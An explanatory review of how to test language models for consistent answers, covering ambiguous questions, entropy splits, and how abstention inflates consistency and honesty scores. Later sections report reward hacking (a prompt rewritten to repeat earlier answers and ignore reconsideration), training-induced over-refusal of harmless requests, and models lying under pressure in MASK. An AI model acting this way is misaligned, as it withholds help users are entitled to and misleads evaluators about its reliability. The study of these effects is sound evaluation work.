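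Adding "in the 1967 film" to the question keeps it in the test. The model in the example might then name Holloway eight times out of ten and Johansson twice. Of the 45 pairs of answers, 29 would match, for a score of 0.64, and every mismatch would be a contradiction.

Huang and colleagues automated this step. Their classifier flagged a question as underspecified and explained what was missing, and then GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote it. The other model answered the rewritten question, so neither model answered its own rewrites. On questions from a search engine, GPT-4o's score for matching the expected answer rose from 37.0% to 57.3%, and Gemini's rose from 38.8% to 50.0%. The only score that fell was Gemini's on TriviaQA, from 76.0% to 74.4%. The classifier still labelled between 14% and 36% of the rewritten questions as underspecified.

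The added detail may give away the answer, because the rewriting model was given the expected answer. The researchers did this deliberately and treat the improvement as an upper bound. They also checked how many words the rewritten questions shared with the answers and found little overlap (below 0.1 on every measure). But a clue can give away the answer without sharing any words with it. "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, the star of *Lost in Translation*?" doesn't name Johansson, but a reader who knows nothing about *The Jungle Book* could answer it by knowing who starred in *Lost in Translation*.

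A rewriter that is given the answer may also change the question to fit it. One of the original questions asks for the richest club in "the championship", and the expected answer is Manchester City. In English football, the Championship is the division below Manchester City's, so a rewriter that had to keep that answer would need to give the word a different meaning.

Leaks can also inflate consistency scores, because a clue to the answer that appears in every wording will produce matching answers. It is safer to have someone who hasn't seen the answer supply the detail, and to add only what is missing, such as the year of the film. The tester can then ask a model to guess the answer from the added words alone, such as "the 1967 film", which should not be enough to identify it.

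Human review remains a large part of the cost. For *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), GPT-5 rewrote 592 questions with several right answers so that only one chosen answer would fit. Annotators, who checked the facts with web searches, accepted 497 of the rewrites unchanged, edited 67 and rejected 28. About one in six therefore needed work. (Even an accurate detail can cause errors, as happened when researchers added dates to questions whose answers had not changed.)

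### Asking about each reading

Naming one film in the question leaves the other untested. A more thorough tester lists the possible readings, asks about each one several times, and compares answers only within a reading. The model in the example might score 0.64 on the 1967 film and 1.0 on the 2016 film, which would show that it answers inconsistently only about the older cast.

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) automated a version of this in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*. One model writes a set of clarifications, such as "'This country' refers to the US" for a question about the president of "this country". The method adds each clarification to the question, collects ten answers to each version, and measures how much the answers vary between versions. If they vary a lot, the question is probably ambiguous.

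The quality of the clarifications made a large difference. On 200 AmbigQA questions, the method ranked an ambiguous question above a clear one 71.7% of the time when GPT-4 wrote the clarifications, and 89.8% when the researchers used the dataset's own. Three years later, Nahum and colleagues used the same method with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a better model, and got 72.0%, almost the same as the first figure, though their set-up was different.

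Models that list the readings of a question themselves often miss some. Tang and colleagues found which correct answers each model could give when told the reading, then tested whether the model could find the same set by itself. Asked once to list all plausible answers, GPT-5.5 produced exactly the right set for 16.8% of 1,000 ambiguous AmbigQA questions, and for 35% of 100 questions with more reliable annotations. Their method, CircleClar, which repeats the request and checks each answer, raised the first figure only to 19.9%. Some failures involved extra answers, but the researchers suggest that omissions are the main limit for larger models.

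People omit readings too. A list with only the 1967 and 2016 films leaves out versions dubbed into French, so a tester using it would mark a reply naming the French voice actor as wrong or count it as a contradiction. If the reply specifies the version, it is better to record it as "other" and check it by hand.

This protocol also requires the most model calls. In Nahum and colleagues' tests, the method from 2023 needed about six calls and 645 output tokens per AmbigQA question. The output rose to about 5,000 tokens when the answers were database queries instead of short facts.

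### Letting the model ask

In ordinary use, a model can ask which film the user means. A tester can allow this and still keep the test controlled by writing the user's side in advance:

1. Choose the 1967 film as the intended reading, without telling the model.
2. If the model asks which film, version or year, reply "The 1967 film."
3. If it asks anything else, reply "I have nothing to add."
4. If it answers without asking, record that and note which film the reply names, if any.
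5. Repeat the test with the 2016 film.

The user has to follow a fixed script because a user who improvised could give different information on each run, and the tester would then be comparing answers to different questions. An improvising user could also reveal the answer.

The main problem is that models rarely ask for clarification. *Why Don't You Know?* tested five models on 539 questions from which GPT-5 and human editors had removed a key detail. GPT-4.1, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B never asked for clarification, and the highest rate, from Llama-3.1-8B, was 3.5%. But the prompt required the models to reply in one sentence and provide "only the answer", which discourages clarifying questions. The rates could also be too high, because the judge's instructions grouped refusals with requests for clarification.

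Failure to notice ambiguity only partly explains why models don't ask for clarification. *Knowing but Not Showing* reports that models often recognised an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but overwhelmingly answered directly when just given the question. Adding retrieved text made them even less likely to ask, because it made the questions easier to answer. A tester could tell models to ask whenever a question is unclear, but would also need to include clear questions, because the instruction could easily make models ask about those too. Wagner's instruction to point out false assumptions had a similar effect, making models object to many sound questions.

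A clarifying question is useful only if its answer shows which reading of the original question is meant. "Which film?" does this for the snake question, but "Do you mean the film or the book?" doesn't distinguish between the two films. Limited evidence suggests that even strong models need help writing useful clarifying questions. For *Why Don't You Know?*, GPT-5 wrote 592 ambiguous questions, each with a clarifying question, and annotators accepted only 348 of the pairs unchanged. Some of the clarifying questions were confusing or referred to things that the ambiguous version no longer mentioned.

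Noticing a flaw is also easier than identifying it. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) planted one of six kinds of flaw, including ambiguity, in questions and their supporting text. Models had to answer or give a code for the flaw that prevented an answer. On the simpler of two test sets, GPT-4o missed few flaws but refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered, and it named the right kind of flaw only 54.1% of the time. Such a model might detect a problem with the snake question but fail to ask about the film.

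Hou and colleagues propose letting the user choose from several clarifications whenever their method finds a question ambiguous. In a consistency test, the script would pick the 1967 film from the list. If the list didn't include that film, the tester would record an omission.

### Sorting the replies by reading

When a tester already has the replies and can't ask again, a judge, either a person or a model, can record which reading each reply addresses. Suppose five of the ten original replies were about the 1967 film, and four of these named Holloway and one named Johansson. The other five were about the 2016 film, and all named Johansson. Of the 20 pairs of replies about the same film, 16 agree, for a score of 0.8. The full set has 24 disagreements, but 20 of them are between replies about different films, so only four are contradictions.

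This works only if the replies show which film they are about. If the model gives only the actor's name, a judge will probably assign every "Johansson" to the 2016 film, including the one that was a wrong answer about the 1967 film. All four contradictions would disappear, and the score would be 1.0. A judge who infers the reading from the answer will always find the answers consistent within each reading. The prompt should therefore ask the model to name both the film and the actor.

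Model judges add errors of their own. In Muhamed and colleagues' study, four models each checked test items that all four had written. On one test set, they approved an average of 91.0% of their own items and 82.1% of the others', although Claude 4 Sonnet approved a smaller share of its own items than of the others'. Agreement between some judges was barely better than chance, with a kappa as low as 0.061. The researchers kept only the items that all four judges approved, and a human expert then accepted 93.1% of a sample from one test set and 88.3% of a sample from the other.

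Judging the quality of a test item is harder than noting which film a reply mentions. The judge in *Why Don't You Know?* agreed with a human on all 150 sampled replies, but it had the simpler task of deciding whether each reply asked for clarification or gave an answer. Sorting replies by how they interpret the question is probably between these tasks in difficulty, depending on how clearly the replies state their interpretation.

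### Splitting disagreement into two parts

Once each reply has a reading, a tester can calculate how much of the variation comes from changes of reading. The usual measure of variation is entropy. If the model gives answer *y* with probability *p*(*y*), the entropy of its answers is:

H(*Y*) = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*)

It is zero if the model always gives the same answer, and one bit if it gives two answers equally often. With *R* for the reading, the total splits into two parts:

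H(*Y*) = I(*Y*; *R*) + H(*Y* | *R*)

The mutual information, I(*Y*; *R*), measures how much knowing the reading reduces uncertainty about the answer. The conditional entropy, H(*Y* | *R*), is the average uncertainty that remains once the reading is known.

Two models can look equally inconsistent for opposite reasons:

| | Model that alternates | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" | "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 film *The Jungle Book*?" |
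| Behaviour | Takes each film half the time, and always names the right actor for it | Picks Holloway or Johansson at random |
| Chance that two answers disagree | 50% | 50% |
| Total entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Part due to readings | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Part within a reading | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Only the guessing model gives unstable answers to a definite question. The model in the ten-reply example falls between the two. Of its 0.97 bits of total entropy, 0.61 come from the change of film and 0.36 from its mixed answers about the 1967 film.

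Hou and colleagues use the same equation, but they take the readings from the model that writes the clarifications, and their total is the entropy of the combined answers to the clarified questions. Suppose a model always answers "Johansson" to the original question but gives the right actor whenever the prompt names the film. With both films equally weighted, their method would measure one bit of ambiguity, even though the model's answers to the original question never vary. This is useful for detecting an ambiguous question, but to explain disagreements that occurred, a tester should use the readings in the actual replies.

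Nahum and colleagues describe two ways the split can mislead. A model that knows only the 2016 cast may answer "Johansson" for both films, so the part due to readings is zero even though the question is ambiguous. The opposite error occurs when two clarifications mean the same thing but get different answers. If a model answers "Holloway" for "the 1967 Disney film" and "Johansson" for "the animated film from 1967", the calculation treats the wordings as two readings and counts the difference as ambiguity.

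This second error is worse for a consistency test because it excuses a contradiction. The tester should group clarifications with the same meaning before the calculation, though a model used for the grouping can also make mistakes.

The researchers also found that the estimate of ambiguity depends on which model answers. When they replaced the answering model with a smaller one from the same family and kept the questions and clarifications the same, the method became up to 4.2 percentage points worse at detecting ambiguity on AmbigQA. Their alternative ignores the answers and measures only how varied the readings are. It detected ambiguity slightly better on average across three benchmarks (63.3% against 60.9%) and used between 1/26 and 1/4 as much output. But it can't replace the split, because it doesn't measure whether answers vary within a reading.

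Answers can also vary within one reading without contradicting each other. A model asked to "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War" can answer "Royalists" one time and "Parliamentarians" the next. Both answers are right, but because the question has only one reading, the calculation puts all of the variation within that reading. The tester should therefore check whether the answers can both be true before treating this variation as instability.

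### Do uncertainty estimates survive ambiguity?

Recent studies show that a general measure of a model's uncertainty, though simpler to use, is a poor substitute for listing a question's possible readings. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, found that current uncertainty estimates perform well on unambiguous questions but are close to random on ambiguous ones. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* found a milder version of this pattern, in which uncertainty was strongly related to errors on clear questions but only weakly on ambiguous ones. Adding information about which questions were ambiguous improved the error predictions.

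*Why Don't You Know?* compared three versions of each of 539 questions: one with a single right answer, one with several, and one with a key detail missing. Models looked less certain than they should have on questions with several right answers, because their answers varied for a legitimate reason. When a detail was missing, they tended to pick one interpretation and repeat it, so they looked more certain than when they gave wrong answers to clear questions.

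The paper scored 16 measures of uncertainty on how well they ranked good and bad answers, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is random. Averaged over five models, all 16 scored lower when questions with missing details were added to the clear ones. The score for semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning before measuring their variation, fell from 0.59 to 0.44, and the score for GPT-4.1's stated confidence fell from 0.86 to 0.31. These results are well above random, unlike those of Tomov and colleagues, but the test mixed clear and unclear questions and counted any definite answer to an unclear one as wrong.

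Newer models had the same weakness. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, three of the four measures based on agreement between answers fell by 0.20 to 0.42 when the unclear questions were added. The measure based on the models' stated confidence fell less, by 0.05 and 0.09.

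## Can a model raise its consistency score by answering less?

A model that replies "I don't know" to every question never contradicts itself. The compatibility, own-label and half-credit rules would all give it 100%. The drop rule would give it no score, and only the failure rule would give it zero.

The same extreme case appears in the theory of imprecise probability, which represents a person's beliefs as a set of probability functions instead of a single one. Someone who has watched a coin land heads in about half of 100 tosses might give heads a probability of 0.5, while someone who knows nothing about the coin could allow every value from 0 to 1. Theorists call the second belief *vacuous*.

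Vacuous beliefs are coherent in the sense that nobody can exploit them with bets. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti assumed that anyone unwilling to buy a bet at some price must be happy to sell it at that price. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, Peter Walley's 1991 theory drops this assumption. A person with vacuous beliefs can then decline both sides of every bet on the coin and never lose.

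But someone who declines every bet can miss a guaranteed profit. Suppose one bet loses 10 if a coin lands heads and wins 15 if it lands tails, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of 5. A fully vacuous belief about two rival hypotheses also stays vacuous after any observation that both allow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, Walley called such states "rather trivial models", suitable for complete ignorance but not very useful in practice.

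A model that never answers is coherent but useless, much like a person whose beliefs are all vacuous. But a vacuous belief describes what someone thinks, while "I don't know" shows only what the model outputs, and the model might have firm beliefs about most of the questions.

### A hundred questions, asked twice

Suppose a tester asks a model 100 questions, each in two wordings. On 60 of them the model always gives the same answer. On the other 40, its two answers agree half the time. If it answers everything, 60 + 20 = 80 pairs agree on average, so it scores 80% under every rule. Abstaining changes the expected scores as follows:

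| What the model does | Pairs with two definite answers | Drop | Compatibility | Own-label | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 100 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Abstains on the 40 unstable questions | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Abstains on a random 40 questions | 60 | 80% | 88% | 88% | 48% |
| Abstains on a random 40% of replies | 36 | 80% | 93% | 45% | 29% |

When the model skips 40 questions at random, it answers about 36 stable and 24 unstable ones. Of these 60 pairs, 48 agree and 12 conflict. The drop score is 48/60, or 80%, the same as before, but the compatibility rule counts the 40 skipped pairs as successes and gives 88%.

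In the last row, the model answers or abstains on each wording separately, so it often answers one and not the other. Both replies are definite in only 36 pairs, so the number of conflicting pairs falls to about seven. The compatibility score rises to 93% even though the model's behaviour has become less predictable.

If *c* is the coverage of pairs and *d* is the share of those pairs that conflict, then:

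drop score = 1 − *d*

compatibility score = 1 − *c* × *d*

Any fall in coverage raises the compatibility score unless *d* rises enough to offset it. The drop score improves only if the model abstains more often on unstable questions than on stable ones, but it can improve even if the model skips some stable questions. For example, if the model skipped 30 unstable questions and 10 stable ones, 55 of the remaining 60 pairs would agree, for a drop score of 92%.

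Recognising which of its answers are unreliable is a useful skill, and a drop score of 100% is an accurate description of the answers the model gave. It is misleading only as a comparison with the 80% of a model that answered everything, since both models are equally unsettled on the same 40 questions. (For a similar reason, Salla and colleagues checked whether the share of "unknown" labels had changed.)

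### Abstaining when the answers disagree

Some systems ask the model a question more than once and abstain if its answers differ. This can be a good way to avoid errors, but it makes a later consistency score circular.

Suppose a system asks the model each of the 100 questions twice, returns the answer if both match, and otherwise replies "I don't know". On average, it answers 80 questions. If the tester scores the same pairs of answers, the score must be 100%, whatever the model believes, because the system has already removed every pair that doesn't match.

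If the tester instead draws a new, unfiltered pair of answers to each of those 80 questions, the pairs agree on the 60 stable questions and on about half of the 20 that passed the filter by chance, for a score of about 70/80, or 87.5%. The filter removed some instability, because the original score was 80%, but the remaining 12.5 points, up to 100%, came from scoring the system on the same criterion it had used to select its answers.

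Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a filter of this kind in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*. Their system prompts a model with a question directly, then again with a list of steps that lead to the answer. For example, the question of which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital becomes three questions: which countries were founders, what their capitals are, and which capital is furthest north. If the two final answers differ, the system returns "I don't know".

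The two answers from leading models agreed only about 70% of the time. A tester who compared only the answers that passed the filter would report perfect consistency, with coverage of about 70%. Madhwal and colleagues avoid this by testing the filter against the correct answers. One of their measures is the chance that the filter rejects a wrong answer more strongly than a right one, with ties counting as half, so a filter that rejects everything scores 0.50. On a set of two-step trivia questions, their filter scored 0.81 for GPT-5.1, while asking the model whether it was sure scored 0.66.

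The other main measure, the F1 score, combines the share of rejected answers that were wrong with the share of wrong answers that the filter rejected. A system that never answers can score very high on it. On one benchmark, Qwen3-8B answered only 11.6% of questions correctly when asked directly, so rejecting all its answers would give an F1 score of about 0.94. The filter scored 0.93 or 0.94, depending on how it presented the steps. Only the first measure, on which it scored 0.73 to 0.74, distinguishes the filter from a system that always abstains.

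Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, combines agreement with two other signals, each between 0 and 1. *A* is the share of three sampled answers that match the majority, *P* measures how similar the answer stays when the question is reworded, and *C* is the share of the answer's main words that appear in the supplied text. The system blocks an answer if:

1 − (*A* + *P* + *C*)/3 > 0.55

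In one test, Hintsanen gave the system 100 questions from TruthfulQA with no supporting text and counted every answer as a hallucination, even if it was true. The filter abstained on 98% to 100% of the questions. A system that never answered would have scored 100%, so the test shows that the filter can block answers but not whether it blocks the ones it should.

Hintsanen's main test had 50 questions, only 10 of which the models were supposed to answer. A model that always abstained would have been 80% accurate, the same as the filter with GPT-4o-mini. But the filter let through correct answers to all 10 answerable questions, and its errors were 10 answers that it should have blocked.

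Many of those failures came from questions whose two sources contradicted each other. The models consistently answered from one source, so their answers were stable enough to pass the filter, which missed 70% of these cases for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. An instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient fixed all of them for these two models, though it also made each model abstain on one answerable question.

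A system can also meet a formal guarantee by answering less. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) samples repeated answers and guarantees, with a chosen probability, that the system will either include an acceptable answer in its output or explicitly abstain. A system that always abstained would satisfy this guarantee, so the paper also reports how often the output includes an acceptable answer when abstaining earns no credit. This figure cannot exceed the share of questions the system can solve.

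### When is this kind of abstention honest?

If a model gives 1961 and then 1962 as someone's birth year, "I don't know" is probably an honest reply. Madhwal and colleagues examined a sample of disagreements from leading models and found that both answers were wrong in 67% of them. Replying "I don't know" in those cases withholds no correct answer, but in most of the others it withholds one that the model had produced.

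A model's answers can also disagree for reasons other than ignorance. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested models on questions about images, sampling ten answers per question and having the model abstain if no answer got more than five votes. The abstentions identified unanswerable questions slightly worse than chance (a correlation of −0.109). The paper attributes the varied answers to ambiguity in how the images were rendered. Ambiguous wording can have the same effect. If a model asked for the capital of Georgia answers "Tbilisi" in one sample and "Atlanta" in another, it knows both capitals, so "I don't know" would be false.

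When a filter outside the model raises the consistency score by withholding answers, crediting the higher score to the model can hide instability, even if the abstentions are honest. Without the filter, the model would contradict itself as often as before. A company can fairly say that its product rarely gives conflicting answers, but that is weak evidence that the model itself has stable beliefs.

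Scoring only the stable answers can also make errors harder to see. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that consistent, systematic errors can escape detection based on agreement. These errors remain in the filtered set, which looks more reliable than the full set.

### MASK and the problem of silence

A test for lying also has to decide whether silence counts as success. Ren and colleagues built MASK from 1,500 examples, each centred on a proposition with a known answer. A *pressure prompt* gives the model a reason to make a false statement, for example by asking it to write a misleading press statement or to continue a draft that contains a falsehood. The researchers compare the resulting statement with the model's belief, which they establish separately with the neutral and indirect questions described at the start. (They skip those questions if the prompt itself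 supplies the facts.)

If the statement conflicts with the belief, the result is a lie. There are two ways to avoid both lying and being explicitly honest:

- *No belief:* the neutral replies conflict or show a lack of knowledge.
- *Evasion:* the reply under pressure gives no clear answer to the proposition.

A model that evades a question or has no belief about the answer is not counted as lying, because lying means stating something one believes to be false, intending someone else to accept it. The honesty score is one minus the share of examples with lies, so a model that always evaded would score 100%.

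The results show how much this matters. The last column below leaves out cases with no belief or an evasion:

| Model | Honest | Lied | Neither | Honesty score | Honest share of honest and lying cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9% | 51% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 55.5% | 33% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 37.0% | 18% |

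Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied least of all the models tested, but it was explicitly honest in fewer than one case in seven. Among cases where a model was either honest or lying, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was honest more often than Llama.

A reader on the forum LessWrong proposed the measure in the last column. Ren and colleagues replied that leaving out different examples for each model might make comparisons unfair, which is also a problem with the drop rule. One of the researchers preferred to keep evasions in the calculation, so that a completely evasive model would count as never lying. But Ren and colleagues acknowledge that this also covers lies of omission, where a model misleads someone by leaving out the truth.

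How non-answers are scored also affects the paper's best-known finding. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Larger models also had consistent beliefs more often. A small model could therefore score better on honesty partly because it had fewer beliefs to contradict.

To check this, Ren and colleagues removed the cases with no belief. The negative correlation between scale and honesty weakened but did not disappear. They also used a stricter score, which counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten attempts at the same prompt. With the same cases removed, that score did not correlate with scale.

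Some of the apparent decline in honesty therefore came from small models having no settled view. Ren and colleagues interpret the rest as evidence that, as models gain knowledge, they are more likely to lie about it under pressure than to refuse or tell the truth. That may be right, but the adjusted score still counts evasions as successes, so it can't distinguish a greater willingness to lie from a lower tendency to evade. Neither version of the score is evidence that scale makes models more honest.

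MASK's labels are also open to dispute. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) had a model judge full transcripts and found low agreement with them, often because the judge saw lies in transcripts that MASK labelled honest. According to the paper, this disagreement is less serious for comparing models than for identifying individual lies.

"No commitment" can also cover replies that repeat a falsehood. In one case from *Just Ask Jev* (2026), a model continued a user's draft that said George Washington Carver was best known for inventing peanut butter. The reference judge recorded no commitment, while Jev, the detector being tested, counted the continuation as an assertion. Another benchmark in that study, DeceptionBench, treats evasive non-answers as deceptive if they serve a deceptive goal. That seems a better rule when the goal is known, but a judge that doesn't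 know the goal can't tell evasion from harmless caution.

### TruthfulQA's second score

An earlier benchmark, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), used a separate score to account for abstention. Its 817 questions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, invite answers based on common misconceptions. Lin, Hilton and Evans count a reply as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, and they note that a model that always says "No comment" is therefore perfectly truthful. For this reason, they also record whether each reply is informative, meaning that it reduces the uncertainty raised by the question.

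| Model | True | Informative | Both | True but uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, default prompt | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 2.2% |
| GPT-3, "helpful" prompt | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% | 36.7% |
| UnifiedQA, smallest version | 58.0% | 49.2% | 8.0% | 50.0% |

The "helpful" prompt, which encouraged truthful answers, nearly tripled GPT-3's truthfulness score, but the share of replies that were both true and informative rose by only 3.2 percentage points. More than 90% of the improvement came from replies that did little or nothing to answer the question. UnifiedQA matched GPT-3's best truthfulness score while giving less than half as many useful answers.

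The "both" column is necessary because the overlap between truth and informativeness can't be calculated from the two separate scores. If the two were independent, about 37% of GPT-3's replies with the "helpful" prompt would have been both true and informative (0.581 × 0.633), but only 21.4% were. The human who took the test gave true answers to 94% of the questions and answers that were both true and informative to 87%, so the questions did not force people to choose between the two.

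These models are old, but the method still applies. However, the informativeness score can also be inflated. Lin and colleagues found that automatic judging was strongly biased towards labelling longer answers as informative, so a long-winded evasion could receive credit. Their main results used human judgements instead.

### Does training push models towards silence?

A model trained to give matching answers can easily do so by giving the same empty reply to every question. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) rewarded a model for answering paraphrases of a question similarly. The training also penalized the model for moving too far from its original version, to prevent outputs that were consistent but trivial. Consistency and accuracy both improved, although some of the consistent answers were wrong.

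Other training methods reward abstention directly. A common scheme gives the most points for a right answer, fewer for abstaining and the fewest for a wrong answer. *KARL* (2026) explains how this can lead to "abstention collapse". The training method samples a group of replies to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a hard question gets only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions always score above average, so the method reinforces them.

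Making the reward for abstaining smaller doesn't solve the problem, because the method divides each score's distance from the average by the group's standard deviation. If one reply in eight abstains and the other seven are wrong, with a gap of *g* points between the two rewards, the abstention's advantage is:

(7*g*/8) ÷ (*g*√7/8) = √7 ≈ 2.6

The size of the score gap cancels out, so training reinforces a tiny advantage over a wrong answer as strongly as a large one. Once every reply in a group is an abstention, the scores are equal and the model learns nothing more from that question.

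The size of the penalty for errors during training affects whether a model abstains selectively. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a small model kept answering maths problems until the penalty passed a threshold. At 1.25 times that threshold, it abstained on 11% of the new problems that it had solved in at most five of eight attempts before training, and on 1% of the rest. At four times the threshold, it abstained even on problems it had always solved before training.

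*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) shows a similar change on one hard logic puzzle. With no penalty for errors, the model was right in 40.6% of attempts, wrong in 48.4%, and never abstained. With a penalty equal to the reward for a right answer, it abstained in 70.3% of attempts and was wrong in 7.8%, so it was right in at most 21.9%. With a penalty five times the reward, it abstained every time. Those replies would be perfectly consistent under the own-label rule, even though the model solved the puzzle in about two out of five attempts when there was no penalty.

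Neither of these studies measured consistency across related questions, so the effect of abstention on a consistency score is inferred. *Abstain-R1* (2026) comes closer to reporting both abstention and consistency. It trained a three-billion-parameter model to abstain on unanswerable questions and explain what was missing. The model got better at abstaining, and its explanations became more consistent. But a model that gives consistent reasons for abstaining may still answer other questions inconsistently.

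The extra abstention in these studies looks like a side effect of the rewards. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term "decision hacking" for cases where a model learns in training to exploit uneven rewards by refusing too many harmless or ambiguous requests. This can happen without the model planning to improve its score, because training reinforces whichever replies are rewarded more.

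Evidence of more deliberate gaming comes from cases without abstention. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Pro revised a system prompt to earn a reward for consistency, in a setting that suggested exploiting the reward. The resulting prompt told the model to find any earlier answer in the conversation, repeat it, and ignore requests to reconsider. It scored 0.86 on the consistency reward but only 0.40 on the measure of what the researchers wanted.

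A model can also raise agreement by influencing what it is tested on. *KnowRL* (2025) had a model write tasks and rewarded it when its judgements about whether it could do them agreed with each other. The model drifted towards tasks that were too simple or too complex, where agreement was easy, so the researchers filtered these out. Ordinary reinforcement could produce this drift, even though it looks strategic.

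A researcher could test whether a model deliberately abstains to raise its consistency score. In some runs but not others, the researcher would tell the model how the score treats "don't know" answers. If the model abstained more only when told that abstaining would help its score, that would be much stronger evidence of gaming than a high abstention rate alone.

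## How can scoring and reporting keep abstention from inflating consistency?

A tester often can't find out why a model abstained, but can report the results so that abstentions aren't mistaken for consistency. The main remedies are to compare models that answer equally often, to give a range instead of a single score, and to penalize contradictions more than non-answers.

### Comparing models at equal coverage

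The simplest step is to report coverage beside the consistency score. In the 100-question example, a model that answers everything scores 80% at full coverage, and one that skips the 40 unstable questions scores 100% at 60% coverage. Readers still can't tell from these figures which model is more consistent, because the first model might also score 100% if it answered only the 60 questions it was most confident about.

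*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for accuracy. One hypothetical model answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy, and another answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first gives fewer wrong answers (0.05% of all questions against 8%), but also fewer right ones (4.95% against 72%). Neither figure shows which model is better at deciding when to abstain.

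Their solution comes from selective prediction, the study of systems that may decline to answer. It plots the error rate among answered questions against coverage. A consistency test can use the same curve, with disagreement in place of error:

1. Collect two answers to every question.
2. Get a confidence figure for each question from some other source, such as the model's stated confidence.
3. Keep the most confident 80% of questions, say, and calculate the share of pairs that agree.
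4. Repeat for other levels of coverage.

For the model that answers all 100 questions, the expected curve depends on how good the confidence figures are:

| Coverage | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence picks out the unstable questions | 80% | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Confidence is useless | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The model that abstains on its own gives only one point, 100% agreement at 60% coverage. That point ties with the first row and beats the second.

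The confidence figure must not come from the two answers being scored. If the tester ranked the questions by whether those answers matched, all 80 agreeing pairs would come first, and the curve would show 100% agreement at every coverage level up to 80%, whether or not the answers were correct.

A tester can also set a limit on disagreement and report the coverage that a model reaches within it. *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues, 2022) did this with a limit on errors instead, for systems that answer questions about images. The best systems were over 70% accurate, but could answer less than 7.5% of the questions when errors were limited to 1%. In the table above, a 10% limit on disagreement would allow 75% coverage in the first row, but no level of coverage would meet that limit in the second.

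Equal coverage still leaves two explanations for a better score. A model may choose better questions to skip, or it may give steadier answers to the rest. Suppose that a share *d*₀ of pairs would conflict if the model answered everything, and that a share *w* of the skipped pairs would have conflicted. If abstaining doesn't change the other answers, the rate of conflict at coverage *c* is:

*d*(*c*) = (*d*₀ − (1 − *c*) × *w*) ÷ *c*

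In the example, *d*₀ is 0.2 and *c* is 0.6. Skipping the unstable questions gives *w* = 0.5 and no conflicts. Skipping at random gives *w* = 0.2 and leaves the conflict rate at 0.2. Any improvement beyond what the formula predicts must come from steadier answers.

Zhang and colleagues used a similar split to study TruthRL, a training method that scores abstentions above errors. They compared it with a filter that left the original model unchanged and withheld an answer when repeated samples differed in meaning. For each method, about 84% of the unanswered questions were ones the original model had got wrong, averaged over nine combinations of model and question set. TruthRL's advantage came from better answers rather than better choices about when to abstain.

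Matching coverage has practical limits. A tester can withhold more of a model's answers but can't restore the ones it never gave, so the tester has to compare two models at the lower coverage. Retraining may not help much either. Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining, and in eight of nine settings the coverage of the three versions differed by less than five percentage points. Two models with equal coverage may also have answered different questions. If each answers 60 questions on a 100-question test, they may have as few as 20 in common.

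### Giving a range instead of a score

Statisticians have a standard way to handle missing answers without guessing what they would have been, which is to calculate the result under the best and worst cases. For a consistency test, an *incomplete pair* is one with at least one non-answer, and the range is:

lowest score = agreeing pairs ÷ all pairs

highest score = (agreeing pairs + incomplete pairs) ÷ all pairs

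Counting every incomplete pair as a disagreement gives the lowest possible score, and counting every one as an agreement gives the highest. The failure rule produces the first score and the compatibility rule the second, so a tester can report both instead of choosing between them. In the ten-pair example, five pairs agree and four are incomplete, so the range is 50% to 90%.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) credits this approach to the economist Charles Manski's 1989 work and recommends starting with the assumption-free range because it is the most credible. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) explains that, for any outcome between 0 and 1, the width of the range equals the share of missing outcomes. Here that share is one minus the coverage of pairs. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with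 Missing Data* (2026) notes that the range shrinks to a single figure if nothing is missing and covers every possible value if everything is missing. A model that never answers would therefore score "0% to 100%".

However, the range is often too wide to use. According to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried worst-case bounds on surveys in 1953 but gave them up because the results were often very conservative. In the 100-question example, the model that answers everything scores exactly 80% and the one that skips the unstable questions scores 60% to 100%, so the ranges don't rank them. That is the right result here, since both models would score 80% if they answered everything.

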